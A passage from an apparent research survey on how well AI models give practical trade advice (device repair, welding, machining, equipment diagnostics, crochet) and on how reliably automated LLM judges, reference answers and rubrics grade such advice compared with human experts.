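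Newer models can also write the code that moves the cutting tool. In *MillBill* (2026), an agent built on GPT-6 Astra left 94.3 percent of the target surface within 0.1 millimetres of the design across 100 simulated parts. The simulation checks shape but would not show a thin bar bending.

### Phones, computers and lost data

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses 991 questions from Reddit, of which 350 are about recovering data, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. Three technicians, each with more than ten years' experience in one of these fields, wrote the reference answers and could consult the five most popular Reddit comments on each question. Three more technicians checked the answers and revised 31 of them.

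Six models answered the questions, and GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked it safe or unsafe. The table gives the English results for phone repair, averaged from the published scores for twenty kinds of phone problem.

| Model | Correctness | Completeness | Percentage judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 4.38 | 75 |
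| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.33 | 2.84 | 47 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.95 | 3.74 | 22 |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.69 | 3.87 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.64 | 3.47 | 13 |

These alarming safety scores are hard to interpret. The judge had to decide whether an answer was unlikely to damage the device, create an electrical risk or otherwise harm a non-expert. Opening a phone always risks damaging its battery and connectors, so a strict judge could fail almost any repair. The models also had to answer in one concise paragraph, which left little room for warnings. The researchers told them to work with the information given, which discouraged questions such as "Has the phone been wet?"

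The models' ranking is also puzzling. Llama 4 gave the least complete answers, yet the judge rated them safe far more often than Claude's, which were the second most complete. Perhaps answers with more steps give the judge more to object to. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this explanation, since it scored highest on everything, but it comes from the same family as the judge, which may favour answers that resemble its own. Comparing the judge's grades with technicians' grades could settle the matter. Rahman and colleagues report no such comparison, though they acknowledge that human experts would provide further validation.

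The scores are weak evidence of what a reference answer adds. GPT-5.4 mini had the technician's solution when it graded correctness but not when it graded completeness. It gave GPT-5.4's phone answers an average of 3.29 for correctness, not far above the level that the instructions describe as missing important technical points. It gave the same answers 4.38 for completeness, where a 4 means that an answer covers most of the important steps. All six models scored higher for completeness than for correctness. The technicians may have included points that are useful but not essential, or the judge may overlook omissions when it has no reference answer, as we would expect of a lay rater. The two scales measure different things, so a proper test would grade completeness both with and without the reference answer.

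The researchers also read some of the low-scoring answers themselves. In data recovery, GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended a disk repair program before the user had copied the failing drive. A good answer can include both steps, but the order matters because the repair program may write to the drive or make it fail completely before anyone has saved the data. A rater who checks each step separately could easily approve an answer that puts them in the wrong order.

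In phone repair, GPT-5.4 sometimes described dangerous battery work, or work that needs a technician, without making clear where the owner should stop. In computer repair, it tended to give long lists of commands without picking out the most likely next step. It sometimes failed to recommend replacing the device when repairing the circuit board was unrealistic. It did better on connectors, flexible cables and faults people can find by looking or taking simple electrical measurements.

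Models often struggled with repairs to Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face. These repairs may require tools and documents that Apple controls, so Rahman and colleagues suggest that some failures reflect unequal access to knowledge as well as poor reasoning. The missing knowledge is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, because people at Apple could write it down for others but have reasons not to. An independent technician might lack it too, so a technician's reference answer may not be enough to settle such questions.

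Because the researchers started from low-scoring answers, their list leaves out any error that the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, missed. If the judge gave a high score to an answer with a plausible but dangerous way to remove a battery, the researchers would have had no reason to read it.

### Welds in photographs and welds by numbers

An older paper, *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?* (Khvatskii, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and the smaller model LLaVA-1.6 on part of an inspector's job. The models judged from photographs whether each weld was acceptable for farm equipment, for recreational vehicles and boats, and for aircraft. One welding expert had already answered the same questions. Welding instructors supplied 95 of the photographs from shop floors and training centres, and the researchers found the other 58 on the web. They left out pictures with labels such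 as "CRACK" that would have given away the answer.

The table gives GPT-4o's results without worked examples, recalculated from the published figures. The last column is its recall, meaning the share of real faults that it flagged. (The study itself uses the word for the share of acceptable welds that a model approved.)

| Photographs and use | Acceptable welds that GPT-4o approved | Unacceptable welds that it rejected |
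|---|---|---|
| Shop floor, vehicles and boats | 22 of 43 | 42 of 52 |
| Shop floor, aircraft | 5 of 12 | 80 of 83 |
| Shop floor, farm equipment | 18 of 26 | 40 of 69 |
| Web, vehicles and boats | 22 of 35 | 19 of 23 |
| Web, aircraft | 7 of 16 | 38 of 42 |
| Web, farm equipment | 24 of 41 | 13 of 17 |

GPT-4o rejected nearly all the welds that the expert considered unfit for aircraft, but also most of the good ones. On the shop-floor photographs, it accepted 29 of the 69 welds that the expert considered unfit for use on a farm.

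Khvatskii and colleagues found that the models did better on web images than on shop-floor images, and suggest that the models had relied on memorised training data. GPT-4o's overall F1 score, which combines the share of its approvals that were right with the share of acceptable welds it approved, was 0.68 on web images and 0.54 on shop-floor images. But F1 also rises when more of the welds are acceptable, as they were in the web images. For farm equipment, a grader who approved every web image would score 0.83, well above GPT-4o's 0.70. The area under the ROC curve, which isn't affected by the share of acceptable welds, was also higher on web images for all three uses, but only by 0.04 to 0.05. The drop on shop-floor images was therefore real but fairly small, and clearer web images might also explain it.

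The expert accepted more welds for vehicles and boats than for farm equipment on the shop-floor photographs (43 against 26), but fewer on the web images (35 against 41). There may be a good reason for this, since farm machinery carries heavy loads, or the expert may have interpreted the three standards differently from one set to the other. A second welder's answers would help to decide between these explanations, but both welders would be judging photographs, which show the surface of a weld and not how deeply it has fused.

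Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models*, tested much newer models on a different welding problem. A spot welder joins metal sheets by squeezing them between two electrodes and passing a current through them. Too little current or time makes a weak joint, and too much sprays out molten metal. Each model suggested a current and a welding time for eleven combinations of materials and conditions, with three attempts at each. Without trial welds, no more than a third of any model's suggestions were acceptable.

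The models then received the results of trial welds from a simulation based on published measurements. After 30 trials, the researchers compared each model's predicted range of workable currents with the real range. They divided the overlap between the two ranges by the total length the ranges covered, so a perfect prediction scores 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 0.13 before the trials to 0.90 after. A specialised statistical method reached 0.87. Access to passages from twelve research papers on spot welding did not consistently help.

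A model's poor first guess suggests that a confident answer with exact settings deserves suspicion. A lay rater might still prefer such an answer to "make some test welds first", which is how engineers would begin. The poor guess does not show that the model knows less than engineers do, because they also find these settings by trial and the researchers did not ask any of them to guess.

### Old answers to changed questions

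Maintenance technicians often have to work out what an alarm means. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this task with 6,690 multiple-choice questions, which software generated from 118 rules that engineers had developed over seven years to monitor equipment such as air handlers, chillers and boilers. Each rule raises an alarm when sensor readings meet its conditions, and lists possible causes or things to check. In one question, a chiller has been off for three hours but is still drawing more than 5 kilowatts, and the right answer is that an oil heater could be running.

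Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 29 models, averaging 73.6 percent across types of equipment, well ahead of a small panel of practitioners. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within a point of it. When the researchers raised the number of answer options from four to ten, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 59.8 percent.

A simple program scored 52.7 percent by choosing the option most similar to the question, which makes the original scores less impressive. But the leading models lost only about two percentage points when the researchers hid words that a question shared with only one of its options, so these models were not relying mainly on shared words.

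De Silva and colleagues then tested whether models were using the conditions in the rules. They swapped "greater than" and "less than" and added a new correct option, "None of the above." In the chiller question, a swap like this would describe a machine that is off and drawing less than 5 kilowatts, which would not justify an alarm. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63 percent of the time and "None of the above" only 21 percent. None of the eight models in the extended test chose it more than 24 percent of the time.

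The 63 percent may overstate the problem. A small oil heater could draw less than 5 kilowatts, so the old answer to the chiller question would still be possible after the swap. The researchers checked the changed questions by hand, but other questions may have the same weakness. A model may also assume, as people taking exams do, that a question about a fault must have a fault as its answer.

Even so, the result resembles the overshadowing that Collins and Thorne describe, since the model gave a familiar answer even though a change had made it wrong. An automated judge with this habit would not help catch such answers, because it would make the same mistake.

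The benchmark is also smaller than it looks. It has 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant cause or action, but each rule produced about 45 of them, and a model that gets one right usually gets the others right too. If n is the number of questions, m the number per rule and ρ the correlation between answers to questions from the same rule, the questions provide about as much information as

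n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was about 0.9, which gives roughly 130. That is too few to say which of the three leading models is best. Anyone who builds a test for a trade would therefore learn more by asking practitioners for new jobs than by rewording the old ones.

### Counting the errors that graders miss

These tests show that certain errors occur, but not how often a lay rater would miss them, because no lay raters graded the answers. One or two machined parts are also too few to estimate an error rate for machining advice in general.

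The tests supply real answers with the mistakes already marked, which a study of raters would need. Researchers could give lay raters and machinists Gemini's plans for the brass part and record which of Karvonen's objections each group raises. They would also have to include some corrected plans, because otherwise a rater who objected to everything would appear to be the best.

The list of objections must also be fairly complete, and a single grader gives no indication of how much is missing. With two graders who work separately, it is possible to make an estimate. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c errors appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

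ab / c.

Suppose one machinist finds 12 errors in a plan, another finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The estimated total is 15, so the first machinist has a recall of 80 percent. Together they found 14, so there is probably one more. This estimate assumes that the errors one machinist misses are no harder than average for the other to find. Machinists who trained in the same way are likely to miss the same errors, so the real total could be higher. Adding a third machinist from a different kind of shop would make the estimate more reliable.

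A second opinion also helps to separate errors from preferences. Andy admits that his objection to using a turning tool where machinists would normally use a grooving tool is quite picky, and another engineer might have left it out. In the repair benchmark, a second technician checked every answer but changed only 3 percent of them. The first technicians may have done excellent work, or the second may have accepted finished answers that they would not have written themselves. Rahman and colleagues could have told which explanation was right if the second technicians had written their own answers before reading the first ones.

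## Validation studies of automated judges

Rahman and colleagues graded repair advice with an automated judge but did not report how its grades compared with technicians'. To validate a judge, researchers have it grade the same answers as a group of experts and measure how often the two agree. They have done this in dietetics, finance, law and software, among other fields. Experts in those fields can usually judge an answer from its text alone, which is less often possible with advice about a trade.

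### Three ways to set up a judge

An automated judge can work alone, with a reference answer or with a rubric, and the knowledge of the trade comes from a different source in each case. The table uses the earlier example of a guide to oiling a tabletop, which doesn't mention the danger of oily rags.

| Set-up | Source of the trade knowledge | When the judge can catch the missing warning |
|---|---|---|
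| Judge alone | The text that the judge learned from | If it connects linseed oil with rags that catch fire |
| Judge with a reference answer | A practitioner's own guide | If that guide has the warning and the judge treats its absence as a fault |
| Judge with a rubric | A practitioner's list of things to check | If the warning is on the list |

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows how much extra information can help a judge. It scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers the judge flags and the share of correct answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. On one set of 500 pairs, a judge scored 0.645 alone, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. With the reference answer, it wrongly flagged only 4.4 percent of the correct answers, so it must have caught about 88 percent of the wrong ones.

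That success was partly due to an easy test, in which correct answers repeated the reference and the judge only had to detect the match. When the judge checked summaries, which people can write well in many ways, a reference answer seemed to make it wrongly flag more correct sentences, though the increase may be due to chance. A reference answer should therefore be more useful for checking the torque of a wheel nut than for checking a machining plan, since two good machinists may hold the same part differently.

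### How 91 percent agreement can hide most of the errors

Suppose a practitioner reads 100 answers about a trade and finds a practical error in 10 of them. An automated judge flags three of those 10, along with two sound answers. The judge and the practitioner agree on 91 answers, the three that both flagged and the 88 that both passed. That is only one more than if the judge had approved every answer.

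Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement that chance would produce, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

The practitioner flags 10 percent of the answers and the judge 5 percent. If both flagged answers at random at those rates, they would both flag 0.5 percent and both pass 85.5 percent, so c is 0.86 and kappa is 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36. The judge caught three of the 10 errors, so its recall is 30 percent.

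A second judge could also agree with the practitioner 91 percent of the time and be far more useful.

| Judge | Errors flagged | Sound answers flagged | Agreement | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| First judge | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 91% | 0.36 | 30% |
| Second judge | 9 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 91% | 0.62 | 90% |

The second judge raises more false alarms, but a practitioner can dismiss eight of those in a few minutes. Nobody is likely to recheck the seven bad answers that the first judge passed. These numbers are invented but plausible, since the first judge's balanced accuracy of 0.64 is almost the same as that of the judge working alone in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*.

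Recall can also mislead if it combines different kinds of error. Suppose the test also included 20 answers with a false torque value, and the first judge caught them all because it had memorized the correct figure. Its recall would rise to 77 percent (23 of 30), although it would still miss seven of the 10 practical errors. Ten errors are also too few to measure recall well, since a judge that catches three of them could have a true recall anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

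Even the three flags may not all be successes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, because in its test a judge could easily flag the right item for the wrong reason. If a judge marks down the guide to oiling a table for being too short, it has missed the actual fault, and it would pass a longer guide that also didn't mention the rags.

### Judges that work alone

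Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 questions from its own field, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer. GPT-4, acting as a judge, and ten lay people for each field did the same task. The table gives the percentage of choices on which they agreed.

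| Who is compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75 | 72 |
| Judge with experts | 64 | 60 |
| Judge, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68 | 64 |
| Judge with lay people | 80 | 80 |

Random choices would agree with the experts half the time. If everyone chose each model's answer equally often, the judge's kappa with the experts, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.28 in dietetics and 0.20 in mental health, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 between experts. Telling the judge to act as an expert helped very little. The judge's agreement figures are all multiples of 4 percent, which is consistent with the researchers counting each of the 25 questions once, so the gain looks like one question in each field.

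The reasons people and the judge gave for their choices are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues found that the judge often overlooked this kind of harm. It tended to repeat details from the answers and to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or upset a client. Like the experts, though, the judge favored answers that referred people to a professional.

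The judge agreed more with lay people than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. If judges also agree more with lay people about trades, a developer who uses one to check lay raters' work will tend to find that it repeats their mistakes.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied when a judge can grade well without help. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with unambiguous answers, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered these questions and another 40 on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench, an existing test. Three people graded each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14 percent of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the same answers. The table gives the kappa between three of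 these judges and the human graders, with separate figures for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | Kappa with no reference | Kappa with its own answer as reference | Kappa with a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
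| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves, unless they were given a human-written reference. With a reference, even the small Qwen model agreed with the human graders more than GPT-4o did without one.

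However, the human graders had the same reference answers as the judges, which would raise their agreement even if a reference answer contained a mistake. The models are also old. Current models can answer many more finance questions, so they should be able to grade more of them alone. But any model will still fail some questions, and developers most need a good judge for those.

Anyone who plans to use a model to judge trade advice could start by having it answer the questions and showing its answers to practitioners. A model that would recommend cement mortar for a wall of soft old brick is unlikely to mark another model down for doing so.

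### Mistakes and gaps in reference answers

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. They also gave the judges references altered to contain a mistake. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with an altered one. Judges marked correct responses wrong because the responses differed from the altered reference, although a few judges detected the mistake and did not follow the reference.

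Kappa was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and experts had confirmed as correct. Practitioners might therefore save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. But they might accept finished text too readily, as the second technicians in the repair benchmark may have.

A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 factual answers that human annotators found correct but an existing data set had marked incorrect because they did not match its references. Judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges with relevant facts from a search scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, grading by the references wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66. So a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may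 only mean that the reference leaves something out.

Gaps like this would be common in the trades. A reference plan based on Karvonen's deep pass would have one, and search results might not fill it, since most of their advice is to use the textbook method.

### Rubrics that contain the expert's knowledge

The best result for automated judges comes from a test for which experts had already written the grading criteria. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. Each criterion had to cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information a grader would need.

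For 101 of the tasks, two experts and several automated judges decided which criteria each answer met. The average kappa between a judge and the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.605 for GPT-4.1. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589, so these judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat lower, at 0.535. Even the experts were far from perfect agreement, which would be a kappa of 1, although the criteria were meant to be objective.

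An automated judge did much worse in a Polish experiment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the exam for members of the board that hears public contract appeals. The exam committee marked the models' written judgments. GPT-4o then marked them too, using the correct legal analysis and criteria from the committee's official documents.

| Model that sat the exam | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Committee's mark for use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for use of law (of 30) |
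|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee scored all three judgments below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o scored them all well above it. GPT-4o also gave almost the same score to the best judgment and the worst, which the committee thought should be disqualified. The committee found that models had cited articles of law that do not exist, though its members admitted that the judgments had looked legally sound at first glance.

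Three judgments are a very small sample, and the committee seems to have known that models wrote them. It may have been stricter as a result, as the physicians who knew which medical answers came from GPT-3 apparently were. But citing an article that doesn't exist is a mistake whether a person or a model does it.

The wording of the criteria probably explains part of the difference from *PRBench*. One Polish criterion was whether the writer used existing, necessary and applicable laws, which a grader can't decide without knowing the law. A *PRBench* criterion might name the law that a good answer should cite. In the case of the old brick house, a grader would need a bricklayer's knowledge to apply "recommends a suitable mortar", but would only have to read the answer to apply "recommends a soft lime mortar and warns against cement". The model and the scoring method may matter too, since GPT-4o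 is older than o4-mini and awarded up to 30 points at a time instead of answering yes or no.

### When a rubric leaves out a criterion

An independent expert who reviewed the *PRBench* criteria agreed with 93.9 percent of them. This suggests that the listed criteria are sound, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gives a rough idea of how well an answer can score when its main fault isn't on the list. The benchmark has 223 tasks from fields such as company acquisitions, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy, and in each one the obvious way to read the situation is wrong. For example, someone asks for a valuation of an offer to buy a company, but the offer's 48-hour deadline suggests that the buyer thinks the company is worth more. An answer scores zero unless it meets all of a few core criteria, which test whether it recognised the real problem.

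The best of 16 models met the core criteria on 27.9 percent of the tasks. Answers that failed these criteria solved the wrong problem, but they were thorough and well organised enough to meet about half of the other criteria. They would therefore have earned roughly half marks without the core criteria.

The same thing could happen with the frozen air conditioner. A technician might forget to include the air filter in her rubric because checking it first is second nature to her. The answer that tells the owner to add refrigerant could then do well on every criterion by naming the right gauge, warning about frostbite and explaining how to read the pressure, even though following it might ruin the compressor.

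A rubric can list mistakes as well as good points. *PRBench* criteria have weights from −10 to 10, and the negative ones subtract points, for instance when an answer discusses an irrelevant section of the tax code. This works for mistakes the expert has seen or can imagine. Maloo's core criteria also describe the mistakes that practitioners expect people to make.

### When criteria conflict

A rubric can include every important criterion without determining which answer is better. Suppose a rubric for a guide to oiling a table has four criteria: the guide warns that oily rags can catch fire, explains how to dispose of them, uses fewer than 100 words, and numbers its steps. Guide A meets the first two criteria and guide B meets the last two. If the safety criteria count for 0.35 each and the other two for 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.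 Without weights, the rubric doesn't favor either guide, though anyone who has oiled furniture would choose A.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source of these weights, tested what judges do in this situation. The researchers gave six models the result for each criterion, so the models did not have to read any answers. The instructions allowed a model to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, the model had to report the result as undetermined. The instructions also forbade majority voting and weighting the criteria.

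With reasoning switched off, all six models handled every clear case correctly, but they named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The 577 choices that stayed the same all favored the answer that met more criteria, which follows a majority rule the models had been forbidden to use.

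Scoring an answer by the number of criteria it meets is dangerous when a rubric has one criterion about a fire and three about layout. Weights reduce the danger but don't remove it. On the *PRBench* scale, four minor criteria worth 3 points each together outweigh a vital one worth 10. Maloo's rule gives a score of zero to any answer that fails a core criterion, so good layout can't make up for a missing warning.

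Models that reasoned before answering broke Pan and colleagues' rule in two of 9,720 judgments, so reasoning largely fixes this weakness when the rule is explicit. But reasoning cannot reveal a rule that the rubric's writer never chose. When GPT-6.1-sol judged real answers using a rubric that did not settle conflicts, it left the assumption behind its verdict unstated in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. A developer who saw those verdicts would not know that the model had made a choice that should have been the practitioner's.

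Experts can also disagree about how much an omission matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners gave the same law essay 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point did so mainly because the essay left out the decisive section of the law. Three automated judges also identified the omission, but gave the essay 5.5 or 6 points. A study that compared the judges with the examiners' average of 5.3 would conclude that they had done well, even though no examiner gave a score close to that average.

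### Which people a judge agrees with

Comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings can make the judge look better, even when experts disagree less sharply, because averaging smooths out each person's quirks. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers in Indian languages, found that on one criterion a judge's correlation was 0.418 with a single person and 0.519 with the average of three people. Two people correlated with each other at 0.474, so the judge looked worse than a person in the first comparison and better in the second.

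In three tests of automated judges for software work, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared each person with the combined rating of the others, as earlier researchers had done for the judges. On this measure, the best judge from each earlier study agreed with people less well than another person did. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. In one of the tests, on notes that describe changes to code, the highest and lowest of six raters were at least two points apart on a five-point scale for nearly half of the ratings. A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge does well on these contested cases or only on the easy ones.

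The choice of human raters can matter even more than how researchers combine their ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Narayanan had a language model score them too. Averaged over the four qualities, the model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

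One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their scores depended partly on the article being summarised and hardly at all on which of the 16 summarising systems had written the summary, whereas the experts' scores did distinguish between the systems. The experts' scores had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' scores, so the judge was no worse than the experts at predicting what the crowdworkers would say.

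These results are encouraging for automated judges. Replacing the crowdworkers with this judge would have brought the grades closer to the experts'. Agreement with the experts also rose from 0.13 to 0.55 in larger versions of the model, though no version agreed closely with the crowdworkers. A developer who had tested the judge only against crowdworkers would have rejected it, even though it agreed moderately well with the experts.

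This is a warning about lay panels, because lay raters can agree with each other while looking for something different from what experts look for. These crowdworkers would have passed the agreement checks that companies often use to assess rating quality.

Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second, which probably increased their agreement. A single expert also matched the other experts better than the judge did (0.76 against 0.55). A judge of summaries has an advantage that a judge of trade advice lacks, because it can check the summaries against the whole article.

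Szymanski and colleagues found the opposite: their judge agreed with lay people more than with experts. Their participants chose between two pieces of advice instead of scoring summaries, and the judge was a different model, so either difference could explain the result. Neither result shows whether a judge of plumbing advice would agree more with plumbers or with lay raters. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups to grade the same answers.

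### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Having several automated judges grade an answer costs less than hiring practitioners, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. Even models from different companies are not fully independent in Goldman's sense, because they learned from much of the same text and their developers trained them in similar ways.

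Mukherjee and colleagues compared the scores that three people and five model judges gave to 1,182 answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two model judges, between two people, and between a model judge and a person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural use of the language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
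| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the checkable requirements of the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58 to 66 percent as much as two people did. On the checkable criterion, a judge and a person agreed 88 percent as much as two people did. If trades follow the same pattern, judges will be most reliable on torque values and wiring code clauses, but several judges may share a mistaken view of whether a beginner could follow the advice. Averaging the judges' scores did not make them match people's scores, because it only made the judges' shared tendencies clearer.

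These correlations can't show who was right, since judges might share an insight that people lack. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to measuring shared mistakes, because it compares verdicts with existing labels. On 92 verdicts that a specialised grading model got wrong on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 27.5 percent. Combining the three models' verdicts did not beat the most accurate single judge on any data set in the study, though the researchers picked that judge after seeing the results.

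A majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single judge, even when the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Three judges like the first one in the 100-answer example would each catch 30 percent of practical errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them will flag a given error only 22 percent of the time. Acting on any single flag would catch 66 percent of errors but raise more false alarms. If all three judges miss the same seven errors, however, no voting rule will find them.

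Judges also tend to be lenient with their own work. Krumdick and colleagues found that models, on average, approved their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when the judge worked alone or used its own answer as the reference, and smaller when it had a human-written reference. Using a judge from another company may only partly solve the problem, because later research links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge as well as to who wrote it. An electrician's short, blunt reply may be less familiar to any model than another model's list of steps.

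One study of judges, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), comes fairly close to manual work. The researchers built a coach for dental hygiene students, who have to learn to handle sharp instruments in a patient's mouth. About 12 percent of the practice scenarios concern the use of instruments. The researchers checked whether judges that run on a local computer scored the coach's feedback much as two commercial models did, and whether any judge favoured its own family of models. They found no clear favouritism, and two of the local judges gave scores close enough to the commercial models' to be worth keeping.

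But Claude Sonnet 5 had written all the scenarios and model responses, and no dental hygienist had graded anything. DeShong and colleagues say that judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, and they present the checks as a way to choose which judges experts should evaluate. They propose that hygienists then grade the feedback without seeing the judges' scores, and that a judge be kept only if it agrees with the hygienists about as well as the hygienists agree with each other.

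In one case, a commercial judge reported invented content in responses where no other judge found any. A majority vote would have treated those reports as false alarms, but the judge may have been the only one to detect real errors. A hygienist could check whether the content was invented by reading the responses.

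## Testing advice by carrying it out

When a grader can't tell from the text whether advice is right, someone can follow the advice and inspect the result. In formal execution, a person or a model translates the instructions into a strict language, and software checks whether they are consistent with one another, much as a compiler checks a program. In physical simulation, software calculates what the steps would do to the material. In a trial, a person does the work. Formal execution and simulation can test thousands of answers without using up material, but they can't reveal mistakes whose effects the software doesn't model.

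### Crochet patterns as programs

Crochet patterns are well suited to being run as code because they already look like computer programs. A crocheter uses a hook to pull yarn into loops called stitches, following short commands with counts and repeats. *CrochetBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on four tasks, using 6,085 patterns from a yarn website.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
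| Name the stitches in a photograph of a finished item | Best F1 score 0.61 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Choose the right instructions for a photograph from four options | Best accuracy 69 percent (Qwen2-VL 72B); guessing would give 25 |
| Write instructions from a photograph | Best word-overlap score 4.9 out of 100 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) |
| Translate human-written instructions into CrochetPARADE, a language that software can compile | 5 to 8 percent of whole programs compiled for the three commercial models |

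A CrochetPARADE program fails if it uses an undefined stitch or leaves a bracket open. Two small open models produced more valid programs than the commercial models, but mostly by copying the examples in the prompt. Larger models were sometimes worse because they invented stitches. The largest Qwen2-VL model did this in 72 percent of its programs, compared with 19 percent for the small one.

One target was a seven-pointed star in blue and brown yarn. GPT-4o and Claude wrote fluent instructions with a list of materials and numbered rounds, and they got the colours right. When software drew the results, no model's instructions produced the right star, including those from Gemini, which had correctly counted seven points. (Li and colleagues describe some of the wrong shapes inconsistently; GPT-4o's is a four-pointed star in their text but a circle in the caption.) A lay rater could easily have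 approved several of these patterns.

Further training also made a model sound better without making it much more competent. After Li and colleagues trained the small Qwen2-VL model on human patterns, its word-overlap score rose from 1.7 to 5.6, higher than any commercial model's, but its patterns still had frequent mistakes in stitch counts and repeats.

### Forty patterns made by hand

Li and colleagues present compiling as a way to avoid costly physical tests. *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution* (Wardle, 2026) checks whether compiling can replace those tests, starting with the benchmark's own scores. Human-written patterns for two unrelated items had an average word overlap of 4.25, which would rank third among the benchmark's models. Replacing every number in a pattern with a random one would ruin it, but the altered patterns still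 scored 64 against the originals.

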